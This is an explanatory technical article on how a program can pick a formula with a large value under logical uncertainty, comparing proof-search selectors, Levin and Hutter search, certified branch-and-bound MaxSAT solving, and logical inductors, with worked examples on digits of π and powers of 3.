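# Choosing formulas with large values under logical uncertainty: proof search and logical inductors

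## What does it mean to choose a formula with a large value under logical uncertainty?

Choosing a formula with a large value under logical uncertainty is a problem in both logic and decision theory. A program receives a finite list of formulas, each of which defines one exact number, and has to return one whose number is large. Mathematics alone determines the numbers, so observing the outside world would not help. The program can't work them all out because that would take far more computation than it has.

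The program can choose a formula in two main ways. It can search for proofs that a formula's number is at least a certain size, or it can estimate the numbers with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns prices to mathematical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can make unbounded profits from them.

The problem in this form is recent and has an informal origin. On 22 August 2019, attendees of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute summer programme had a day to write up their ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists Donald Hobson's "Logical Optimizers" among the resulting posts. Because "optimizer" has more than one sense, *selector* is a less ambiguous word for a program that takes a list of formulas, tries to return one with a large value, and does nothing else.

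### Formulas and their values

A formal theory is a collection of axioms in a precise language, with rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. A computer can check a proof mechanically, and it can list all the proofs of a theory one after another for as long as it runs.

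A formula with one free variable can name a number if the theory proves that exactly one number fits the formula. That number is the formula's *value*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "ν² = 9 and ν > 0", whose value is 3. Choosing a formula with a large value is difficult only because proving which number fits can be much harder than proving that exactly one does.

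Often a proof exists but takes too much work to find. The digits of π are computable, so for any n, some program prints the nth digit after finitely many steps, and the record of its run can be turned into a proof. A proof of the value of the 10^100th digit therefore exists. But Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge that calculating the 10^100th binary digit is likely intractable. They also say that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone could guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than roughly n steps.

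In other cases, more proof search will not determine a formula's value. A statement is undecidable in a theory if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The standard example comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the natural numbers, they neither prove nor refute their own consistency. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the formula "1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, 0 otherwise" has exactly one value, but cannot prove which. When judging a choice, we use the formula's value in the ordinary natural numbers, which here is 1. No general procedure can distinguish undecidable statements from those with very long proofs, so a selector that has failed to find a proof cannot in general determine whether it should keep searching.

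### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Suppose an onlooker knows exactly which program the computer runs. She may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and she has to look at the coin to remove it. But she may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not had time to do the same. This is logical uncertainty, which she could remove by thinking, without observing anything new.

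Most practical situations involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an imaginary video-game player, Alexei, who has only empirical uncertainty because he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his mind. He may wonder which game he is playing, but he always knows what follows from the rules of a given deterministic game. A selector has only logical uncertainty, since it has the exact text of every formula but is uncertain about the formulas' values.

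### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for it

The laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact such as a digit of π. One of these laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since A cannot hold without B. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, so any sentence implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". It follows that Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the probability of φ must be 0.

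Someone who has not computed the digit would like to say "about 10%", but the laws of probability permit only 1 or 0, whichever is correct. They assume *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what she knows. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, reasoners cannot be uncertain about logical facts as long as their beliefs "respect basic logical constraints". Any solution would have to loosen those constraints for a reasoner who has not finished thinking.

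How to loosen these constraints is an old question, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem back at least to Good in 1950. In 1967, Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Hacking proposed in the same year that a reasoner should have to satisfy Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't specify which probabilities to hold before the proof is found, and a selector needs those probabilities.

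The Dutch book argument, the classic defence of the probability laws, runs into the same trouble. If a person's betting odds break the laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that together are certain to lose them money. Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee such a loss by knowing just one logical fact that the other person does not. A bookmaker who has computed the 87,653rd digit of π is certain to take money from a person who offers honest 10% odds on it, and it is hard to see what that person did wrong other than not computing the digit.

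Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a choice between an option that pays the 10^100th binary digit of π and one that pays 0.6 for sure. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, recommends calculating the digit, then taking the first option if the digit is 1 and the second if it is 0. Nobody can follow this advice, because the calculation is infeasible. Yet most people would say that taking the 0.6 is reasonable if no feasible method predicts such digits better than a coin flip, and a theory of choice without omniscience should explain why.

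### The task and the shortfall

Let the list be X₁, …, Xₙ, and let v₁, …, vₙ be the values of the formulas, each a number between 0 and 1. A selector reads the list, computes for as long as its budget allows, and returns one of the formulas, say Xᵢ. The *shortfall* of that choice is the best value on the list minus the value chosen:

shortfall = max(v₁, …, vₙ) − vᵢ

A shortfall of 0 means that no formula on the list has a larger value than the one the selector returned. With unlimited time and a list of computable formulas, the task is trivial because the selector can compute every value and return the formula with the largest. Under a time limit, it may have to return a formula without determining its value. The selector is "non-agentic" in the sense that it returns a choice without acting on its surroundings, a distinction that a later section examines.

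### The four-formula example

A small list of formulas shows the difficulties. It extends the choice between a binary digit of π and a sure 0.6, but uses decimal digits, each divided by 9 so that its value lies between 0 and 1.

| Formula | What it defines | Lower bound that is easy to prove | Mean, treating the unknown digits as random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | the (10^100)th decimal digit of π, divided by 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
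| C | the larger of the next two digits of π, divided by 9 | 0 | about 0.683 |
| D | the last digit of 3^(10^50 + 2), divided by 9 | 1/9 | about 0.556 |

The means for B and C assume that far digits of π behave like independent draws in which each of the ten digits is equally likely. Nobody has proved this, but it is a sensible guess for someone who knows of no pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point about the digit in B, saying they would distrust a reasoner who felt almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit is a 9. Under the assumption, the average digit is 4.5, so the mean for B is 4.5/9 = 0.5. For C, the larger of two random digits is at most k when both of them are, which has probability ((k + 1)/10)². Using this for k from 0 to 9 gives a mean of 6.15 for the larger digit, so the mean for C is 6.15/9, or about 0.683.

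D looks as hard to compute as B, because 3^(10^50 + 2) has about 4.8 × 10^49 digits. Someone who knows only that the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, and who ignores the exponent, will treat the four digits as equally likely. Their average is 5, so the estimate for D is 5/9, or about 0.556, which puts D third, behind C and A.

However, the last digit can be worked out from the exponent. The cycle has length four, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 4 matters. 10^50 is a multiple of 100 and hence of 4, so 10^50 + 2 leaves remainder 2, and the last digit is the second in the cycle, 9. The value of D is therefore exactly 1. No value can exceed 1, so D is a best choice from the list whatever the values of B and C, and a selector that has found this short argument can ignore the digits of π.

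The list therefore contains two kinds of ignorance that are hard to tell apart. A little thought reveals a shortcut for D and moves its estimate from 0.556 to 1, but nobody knows of a shortcut for B or C. A selector with a limited budget does not know in advance which of its formulas are like D, so much of the skill in the task would lie in choosing the formulas where more thought would help.

### What would count as a good choice?

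Returning D is plainly right for a selector that has found the argument about the exponent. Before the selector finds it, whether returning D is right depends on the standard for judging choices, and at least three standards are reasonable.

One approach is to judge each formula by the largest lower bound that the selector has proved for its value. A has a proved bound of 0.6. B and C have a bound of only 0, because each digit of π involved might be 0. D has a bound of 1/9, because every power of 3 is odd and so cannot end in 0. The selector therefore returns A. The main advantage of this approach is that its reasoning does not depend on how the digits of π behave. Its disadvantage is that it ignores all evidence short of proof, however strong.

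Another standard is a high expected value, by which C beats A, 0.683 to 0.6. Choosing C is a gamble, because its value falls below 0.6 whenever both of its digits are 5 or less, which has probability 0.36 if the digits are treated as random. Someone who cares only about the average should take the gamble, but someone who needs at least 0.6 should not. The bigger difficulty is that the expected value depends on the reasoner's estimates. For a logically omniscient reasoner, the expected value of C is its true value, not 0.683. The standard therefore needs an account of which estimates a limited reasoner should hold. Without one, a selector with unreasonable estimates can meet the standard perfectly while choosing badly.

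The last possibility is to require that, on average over many lists, the true value of the chosen formula falls only slightly short of the best value on the list. If the values do not depend on the choice, the best value on a given list is the same whatever the selector returns, so the formula with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected shortfall. But expected value is relative to the selector's own estimates, whereas an average of true shortfalls over thousands of lists would expose estimates that are systematically wrong.

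Requiring a selector's average shortfall to go to zero would again amount to requiring omniscience. Suppose each list in an endless series contains A and new versions of B and C, built from far digits of π that earlier lists did not use, but no D. If the digits behave as random, the best value on such a list averages about 0.81. Always returning C earns about 0.683, an average shortfall of about 0.126, and always returning A leaves a shortfall of about 0.21. If the selector really cannot predict the digits, no feasible method can get its average shortfall below about 0.126. It would be fairer to compare the selector with other methods that run under similar limits.

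Oesterheld and colleagues take a related approach to what they call a boundedly rational inductive agent, a learner that faces a series of choices and sees the reward of each option it takes. Roughly, it has to test every efficiently computable strategy infinitely often and follow the ones that achieve the high rewards claimed for them. Two of their theorems parallel the standards of proved bounds and expected values. If the learner can efficiently identify an option in every round whose reward is guaranteed to be at least some efficiently computable amount, then in the limit its average reward is at least the average of those amounts. If some option instead gives rewards that no efficient method can distinguish from random draws with known means, then in the limit the learner's average reward is at least the average of those means. For example, if the learner repeatedly chooses between a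 reward equal to a distant binary digit of π and a guaranteed reward, it learns to choose the digit almost always when the guaranteed reward is below 1/2 and the guaranteed reward almost always when it is above 1/2.

These results hold in the limit, so the learner may do badly for any finite initial period. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could prescribe the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. The results also rely on feedback, but a selector that returns B will probably never receive B's value. It therefore has to learn about far digits of π from earlier ones that somebody has computed.

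Shortfall can also fail to distinguish a better choice from a worse one when a formula on the list describes the selector itself. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a decision problem of this kind, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which carries over directly to formulas. Suppose the list contains two formulas, 1/2 and "1 if this selector, given this list, returns the formula 1/2, and 0 otherwise". If the selector returns 1/2, the other formula has value 1, so the shortfall is 1/2. If it returns the other formula, that formula has value 0, and the shortfall is again 1/2. Every deterministic selector has the same shortfall on this list, even though one that returns 1/2 obtains 1/2 and one that returns the other formula obtains 0. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore judge their learners by the rewards they actually obtain and leave the rewards of untaken options undefined.

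## How does proof search choose a formula?

A proof-search selector compares formulas only by the lower bounds it can prove on their values. It searches through the proofs of a theory such as Peano arithmetic, records every proof that a listed formula has at least a certain value, and returns the formula with the highest bound when time runs out. It needs no feedback on earlier choices.

### The algorithm

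In its simplest form, the proof-search selector works as follows.

1. Set the lower bound of every formula to 0, which is safe because all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the next string of symbols, going by length and alphabetically among strings of equal length.
3. Check whether the string is a proof in the theory. If it isn't, go back to step 2.
4. If the proof ends in the line "the value of Xᵢ is at least q", where Xᵢ is on the list and q is a fraction larger than the current lower bound of Xᵢ, replace that bound with q. Go back to step 2.
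5. When time runs out, return the formula with the largest lower bound. If several formulas tie, return the earliest on the list.

The number that step 4 stores is the formula's *certified lower bound*. There are only finitely many strings of each length, so with enough time the search reaches every proof. Step 4 accepts only one form of last line, but this doesn't exclude any lower bound that the theory can prove. For example, a proof of "the value of D is 1" can be extended by a line or two to prove "the value of D is at least 1".

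The same search can also find upper bounds. Every formula starts with an upper bound of 1, and the selector lowers the bound on Xᵢ to r when it finds a proof that the value of Xᵢ is at most r, for some r smaller than the current bound. Let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the lower and upper bounds on Xᵢ. The selector can stop early once Lᵢ is at least as large as the upper bound of every other formula. For each other formula Xⱼ, we then have vᵢ ≥ Lᵢ ≥ Uⱼ ≥ vⱼ, so no formula on the list has a larger value than Xᵢ.

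If time runs out first, the bounds still limit how far the chosen formula's value can fall below the largest value. Suppose the selector has proved that X₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and X₂ between 0.3 and 0.65. If it chooses X₁, X₂ might turn out to be larger, but by at most 0.65 − 0.6 = 0.05.

### What the bounds guarantee

If the theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers, the certified bound never exceeds the true value, because the theory proves each bound. Without soundness, the bounds may be worthless. For example, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including "the value of A is at least 1". Consistency is enough for a formula that provably describes the output of a halting program. If the output were below q, the record of the program's run would give a proof of this, which would contradict any proof that the output is at least q.

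The certified bound also never falls over time, because step 4 only replaces a bound with a larger one, but the true value of the selector's choice can fall. For example, when all the bounds are 0, the selector returns the first formula on the list. If that formula is B, the selector returns B until it proves that A is at least 0.6, and then switches to A. If the digit in B is a 9, the extra search has lowered the true value of its choice from 1 to 0.6.

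For computable values, the bound converges to the true value. Suppose a program computes ever better approximations to a formula's value, and the theory proves that the nth approximation is off by at most 1/2ⁿ. For any fraction q below the true value, some approximation is accurate enough to show that the value exceeds q. The finite computation of that approximation gives a proof, which the search eventually finds. The bound therefore eventually exceeds every fraction below the value, and by soundness it never exceeds the value itself.

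The theory must be able to prove that the program computes the formula's value. For example, a program that prints "1" computes the value of the formula "1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, 0 otherwise". Peano arithmetic can't prove that this program is correct, so the argument does not apply.

For the selector to choose well, only the bound on the best formula has to converge. Suppose Xⱼ has the largest value on the list, vⱼ, and its certified lower bound Lⱼ is within ε of vⱼ. The selector returns some formula Xᵢ whose bound is at least as large, so vᵢ ≥ Lᵢ ≥ Lⱼ ≥ vⱼ − ε. The value of Xᵢ is therefore at most ε below the largest, however poor the bounds on the other formulas are. This argument assumes the values are fixed before the selector chooses. A later section covers the problems raised by proofs about the selector's own choice.

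No algorithm can compute how long convergence will take for every formula. For any program P, we can write a formula whose value is 1 if P halts and 0 otherwise. Its certified bound always converges, because if P halts, its run supplies a proof that the value is 1, and if P doesn't halt, the initial bound of 0 is already correct. If we could compute a deadline for convergence, we could run the search until then and, if the bound was still 0, conclude that P never halts. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

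### Long proofs and missing proofs

The number of strings to check grows exponentially with length, roughly doubling with each added binary digit. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) counts fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of up to l binary digits and estimates that checking one takes on the order of l² steps. There are about 2 × 10^301 strings of up to 1,000 binary digits, which is the length of 125 characters of ordinary text.

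Nobody knows whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) reprints a 1973 note in which the mathematician Leonid Levin remarked that nobody had proved that finding proofs takes longer than testing them. The question is closely tied to P versus NP, which asks whether computers can always find solutions quickly when they can check them quickly. Most researchers expect that they cannot. But Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, still held that we have "no idea about intrinsic difficulty" of such tasks.

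Some true bounds have no proof. For example, let P be a program that goes through the proofs of Peano arithmetic one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1, and let N be the formula "1 if P never halts, 0 otherwise". N is another form of the consistency formula, so its value is 1, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Since N can only be 0 or 1, even a proof that its value is at least 0.01 would imply that it is 1, so no such proof exists either. The certified bound of N therefore stays at 0, and a selector choosing between N and A returns A however long it searches, with a shortfall of 0.4.

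Missing proofs can also keep the search running after it has found the right answer. If we replace N with the opposite formula, "1 if P halts, 0 otherwise", whose value is 0, the selector correctly returns A. But no proof in Peano arithmetic lowers the new formula's upper bound below 1, so the selector can never establish that it is finished.

Stronger axioms help only in part. If we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the selector can prove that the value of N is 1. But the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, so if we define a new formula using a program that looks for a contradiction in the enlarged theory, the selector cannot prove that formula's value.

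### The four-formula example

At the start, all four formulas have a bound of 0, and the selector would return A because it comes first. The proof that 0.6 is at least 0.6 is very short, so A soon has a certified bound of 0.6. The easy bound of 1/9 for D doesn't change the choice, because it is lower than A's. The selector keeps choosing A until it reaches the argument about the exponent, which proves that D is 1. It then switches to D and can stop.

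If the budget runs out before the search finds that proof, the selector returns A and its shortfall is 0.4. This could easily happen. A person can write the argument in a few lines, but a formal proof in bare arithmetic also has to define powers and remainders, and it may well need more than 1,000 binary digits. A search in order of length would then have to check more than 10^301 strings, which no physical computer could do.

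The selector does not use C's average value, so it ranks C above A only if it finds a proof that at least one of the two digits of π in C is 6 or more. This is likely if the digits behave as random, but the only known way to prove it is to compute them. On the infinite series of lists without D, requiring a proof leaves a larger average shortfall than always choosing C. A later section considers whether an expected-value rule could justify this requirement.

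### Levin's universal search

The length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The record of a long calculation may have millions of digits, although a short program can print it quickly. Levin's universal search therefore searches through programs instead of proofs. It gives each program a share of the time and checks whatever the program prints.

The method applies to any task whose solutions are easy to check. *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin's overview of his work in this area, treats finding a proof of a theorem as the reverse of an easy task, reading off the theorem from a proof.

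*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer, which runs one program at a time. The search runs in phases of t = 2, 4, 8, … steps. In each phase, it runs every program of length l up to log₂ t for t/2^l steps. A 10-digit program therefore gets 1/1024 of the phase, and an 11-digit program gets half as much. Programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the shares add up to at most 1.

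A program of length l that needs m steps to print a solution and have it checked succeeds in the first phase for which t/2^l is at least m. Since each phase is twice as long as the one before, this phase lasts at most 2^(l+1) · m steps, and all the phases up to and including it last less than twice that, or 2^(l+2) · m. Chedid gives the bound as 2^(l+1) · m, using an argument of Solomonoff's that assumes the program finishes exactly at the end of its allowance. In both bounds, the factor depends on the program but not on the problem instance, so universal search is slower than any given program by at most a constant factor.

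The order in which solutions appear depends on a quantity that Levin calls Kt. The Kt of a proof is the smallest possible sum of the length in bits of a program that prints it and the base-2 logarithm of the time taken to print and check it. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) proves that searching in order of increasing Kt is the fastest method up to a constant factor. This search gets through all proofs with Kt up to k in roughly 2^k steps.

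For example, suppose a program of 100 binary digits prints a proof of a million digits, and printing and checking take 10^12 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 10^12 is about 40, so the proof's Kt is at most about 140. A proof of 300 digits that no shorter program can print has a Kt of at least 300. Universal search reaches the million-digit proof first, while a search by length would probably never reach it.

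A selector can use this method with two small changes. It treats everything a program prints as a candidate proof of a lower bound, and it continues after the first success to look for better bounds. The earlier guarantees still hold because the selector checks each proof and, for every proof, some program prints it. If a program of length l can produce in m steps a proof that some formula is worth at least q, the selector has a certified bound of at least q after at most 2^(l+2) · m steps.

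The weakness is the factor of 2^l, which is about 1.2 × 10^24 for a program of 10 bytes, or 80 binary digits. If such a program finds a proof in a microsecond, a guarantee with this factor allows universal search to take 38 billion years. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether some universal search could have a slowdown that grows only polynomially with the program's length, and showed that this would imply P = NP.

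Trevisan's argument uses puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. For every solvable puzzle, some program has the solution written into it and prints it when given that puzzle. This program is hardly longer than the puzzle and runs almost instantly. A universal search with only a polynomial slowdown relative to this program would therefore solve every solvable puzzle in polynomial time. These puzzles are among the hardest problems with quickly checkable solutions, so a fast method for them would give a fast method for all such problems.

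This result describes how the slowdown grows over all programs, but leaves open how large it must be in the cases people care about. Levin suspects that the constants need not be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for moving about in trees, yet people prove difficult theorems, which suggests they have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He admits this is only a feeling. He also points out that every digit the programming language wastes doubles the time, so a practical universal search would need a very concise language.

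A searcher can shorten programs by reusing earlier results. Chedid describes Solomonoff's proposal to store the solutions already found and let new programs refer to them. A selector that receives many lists could store the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1 as a lemma. If this shortened the program that prints the proof for D by 20 bits, the search would be about a million times faster.

### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's algorithm uses proof search to find faster ways of computing a function. It starts from a program p₀, or more generally a specification, that defines the function. It searches for proofs that another program p gives the same output on every input and never takes longer than a stated time bound tₚ. The proof covers every output, so, unlike Levin search, the algorithm does not need to check outputs individually.

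Formula D shows why this could help a selector. Suppose p₀ computes the last digit of 3ⁿ by repeatedly multiplying by 3 and keeping every digit. A much faster program reads the last two binary digits of n, which give its remainder after division by 4, and looks up the answer in the list 1, 3, 9, 7. A short proof shows that the two programs always agree.

The algorithm runs three processes side by side:

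- Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all proofs, and whenever one shows that a program p is equivalent to p₀ and runs within the bound tₚ, it adds the pair to a list.
- Process B also gets 10%. It computes the time bounds on that list for the actual input x and keeps track of the program with the smallest one. Each pair gets a share of 2^−(l(p) + l(tₚ)), as in Levin search, where l(p) and l(tₚ) are the lengths of the program and of its time bound.
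- Process C gets 80%. It runs the program that currently has the smallest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time and switching when process B finds a better program. It begins with p₀. When a program halts, process C prints its output and ends the whole computation.

Hutter proves the following bound for every program p that is provably equivalent to p₀ and provably runs within tₚ:

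T(x) ≤ 5 · tₚ(x) + dₚ · s(x) + cₚ

Here T(x) is the algorithm's total running time on the input x, and s(x) is the time it takes to compute the number tₚ(x). The constants are

dₚ = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(tₚ))

cₚ = 40 · 2^(l(proof) + 1) · O(l(proof)²)

where l(proof) is the length of the proof about p and tₚ. The expression O(l(proof)²) stands for the cost of checking a proof, which is at most a fixed multiple of the square of its length.

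The factor of 5 comes from process C. Because of restarting and overshooting, process C can need up to 4 · tₚ(x) steps. It gets 80% of the time, so these steps take up to 4/0.8 = 5 times tₚ(x). The constant cₚ is the time process A takes to go through all the shorter proofs. It does not depend on x, so if tₚ(x) keeps growing, cₚ becomes negligible compared with tₚ(x) on large enough inputs.

On inputs of realistic size, cₚ matters most. If the proof has 1,000 binary digits, the factor 40 · 2^1001 is already about 9 × 10^302, before counting the time spent checking. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^35. Even the very slow method for D, repeated multiplication, takes only around 10^99 elementary steps. Process C runs that method from the start, so Hutter's algorithm would finish multiplying long before process A reached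 a 1,000-digit proof of the shortcut. The factor dₚ causes a similar problem because it doubles with every extra digit in the program or its time bound.

Hutter calls these constants "tremendous" and suggests several ways to reduce their effect. Process A does not depend on the input, so an algorithm that faces many inputs needs to run the proof search only once. Better theorem provers could also replace the blind enumeration of proofs. But unless P = NP, no general method can make the additive term grow only polynomially with the length of the program and its proof. As Trevisan points out, the programs with a built-in solution also have short proofs of correctness.

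Hutter's algorithm is less suited to a deadline than the proof-search selector because it prints nothing until it has the exact output. If its task were to compute every value on a list and return the best formula, the digits of π in B and C could delay it indefinitely, whereas the selector would return A when its time ran out.

Both methods rely on the soundness of their proof system, which the system itself cannot prove. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that a formal proof of the algorithm's correctness would prove the consistency of the proof system, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Similarly, if Peano arithmetic could prove that all of the selector's bounds are true, it could prove that the selector never finds a proof of "0 is at least 1/2". Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything.

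### Branch-and-bound on finite problems

Lower and upper bounds are much more practical when the problem is finite. MaxSAT is the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so as to satisfy as many of a list of conditions as possible. Each assignment can be treated as a formula whose value is the fraction of conditions it satisfies. The difficulty is the reverse of the selector's, because each value is easy to compute but there are 2ⁿ assignments to choose from.

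Branch-and-bound avoids checking the whole list. It fixes the variables one at a time, which divides the assignments into branches, and calculates an upper bound for each branch. Any complete assignment it finds gives a lower bound on the maximum value. The solver can discard a branch once its upper bound is no higher than the best value found so far.

Take three variables and five conditions: "x", "y or not x", "not y", "x or z" and "not z". Making x and y true and z false satisfies every condition except "not y", for a value of 0.8. The other assignments can't beat this:

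| Branch | Condition that must fail | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | "not y" | 0.8 |
| x true, y false | "y or not x" | 0.8 |
| x false | "x" | 0.8 |

The solver has evaluated one of the eight assignments, and the bounds show that none of the other seven is better. The solver is applying the selector's rule for stopping early to whole groups of options at once. On a finite problem the rule always applies eventually, because checking every assignment proves which is best.

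SAT-based optimisation finds its bounds by solving a series of yes-or-no problems. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions has a solution, looks for an assignment that satisfies at least k of the original conditions. If one exists, k is a lower bound on the maximum, and the optimiser raises k. If none exists, k − 1 is an upper bound, and the last assignment found is optimal.

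Solvers are complicated programs, and a bug can make one report a solution as optimal when it isn't. Many SAT solvers therefore write out a formal proof of their answer, which a separate program can check. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) extended this practice to MaxCDCL, the leading branch-and-bound solver for MaxSAT. In the paper's experiments, writing the proofs added limited overhead, but checking them was still difficult.

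## How does a logical inductor estimate a value that has not been proved?

A logical inductor estimates unproved values by running an imaginary market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so its price can serve as a probability. A selector can combine the prices of sentences such as "the value of B is greater than 1/3" into an estimate of the value of formula B. It can do the same for the other formulas and return the one with the highest estimate.

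Proof search only sorts statements into "proved" and "not proved yet". *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point about programs that act on a statement only if they can prove it within a fixed budget, and presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to the unproved statements.

### Prices and theorems

A market here is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price, a fraction between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues want the prices to record only what a reasoner has worked out so far. Their example is a long sentence of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even". A person can find out whether it is true by counting the ones, but doesn't know until then.

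Theorems reach the market through a deductive process, which publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A logical inductor therefore runs alongside a proof search, rather than replacing it, and estimates its results in advance.

We value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true by considering all the possibilities that remain open. A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes all the sentences published so far true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, once the process has published "φ or ψ", no plausible world makes both φ and ψ false. A plausible world can still be arithmetically impossible. Until the process publishes something that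 rules it out, some plausible world makes the 10^100th digit of π both a 3 and a 7.

### Traders

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including day n. If φ costs 0.4 and ψ costs 0.3, a trader that buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays 1.2 and receives 0.6, a net cost of 0.6. The trade is worth 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 in a world where φ is true and ψ is false. If φ is false and ψ is true, the trader owes 2 on the shares it sold, so the trade is worth −2 − 0.6 = −2.6.

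A trader's strategy has to vary continuously with the prices, which in effect means that the trader sees them with only finite precision. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. Buying χ is profitable when the price is below 0.5, because χ then pays 1, and selling it is profitable at any other price, because χ then pays 0. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would therefore profit at every price. With a continuous strategy, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between.

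The polynomial time limit is partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues say a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose a market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence on some day t, all the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader could lose up to t/2. From day t on, every share is worth 1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 0.5 a day without end.

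The general definition looks at everything the trader's holdings might be worth. Let T₁, T₂, … be its trades, including the cash it pays and receives, and let W(T) be the worth of a set of trades T in the world W. The trader's *plausible net worths* are the numbers

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n.

A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worths have a lower bound but no upper bound. In the example, the lower bound is −t/2. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

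A trader can exploit a market even if none of the sentences it buys is ever proved. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one holding pays 10 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by at least 5. If the prices allowed the trader to repeat this forever, it would exploit the market.

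The criterion is weaker than the Dutch book standard, under which anyone who offers 10% odds on an uncomputed digit of π is irrational. A bookmaker who knows the 87,653rd digit can still win one bet against a logical inductor. The inductor would violate the criterion only if an efficient betting method could win an unlimited amount from it while risking a limited amount.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. On each day n, their algorithm does the following.

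1. **List the traders.** No general procedure can tell whether a program always runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it has used the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program has not printed a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list, and the kth trader joins the market on day k.
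2. **Cap the losses.** The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It works out how much money a copy has left in each plausible world and how much the day's trade could lose there, and scales the trade down if the copy could overspend in any of them. If the original trader's earlier trades have already lost b or more in some world that was plausible at the time, the copy stops trading for good.
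3. **Combine the traders.** The algorithm adds up all the copies' trades, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The result is a single trader.
4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

The budgets and weights ensure that the combined trader exploits the market if any trader does. A trader that exploits the market can lose only a limited amount, so the budget never restricts its copy with a large enough b. That copy makes unbounded profits, and so does any fixed fraction of it. The other copies can't cancel these profits, because with these weights all the copies together can lose at most 2.

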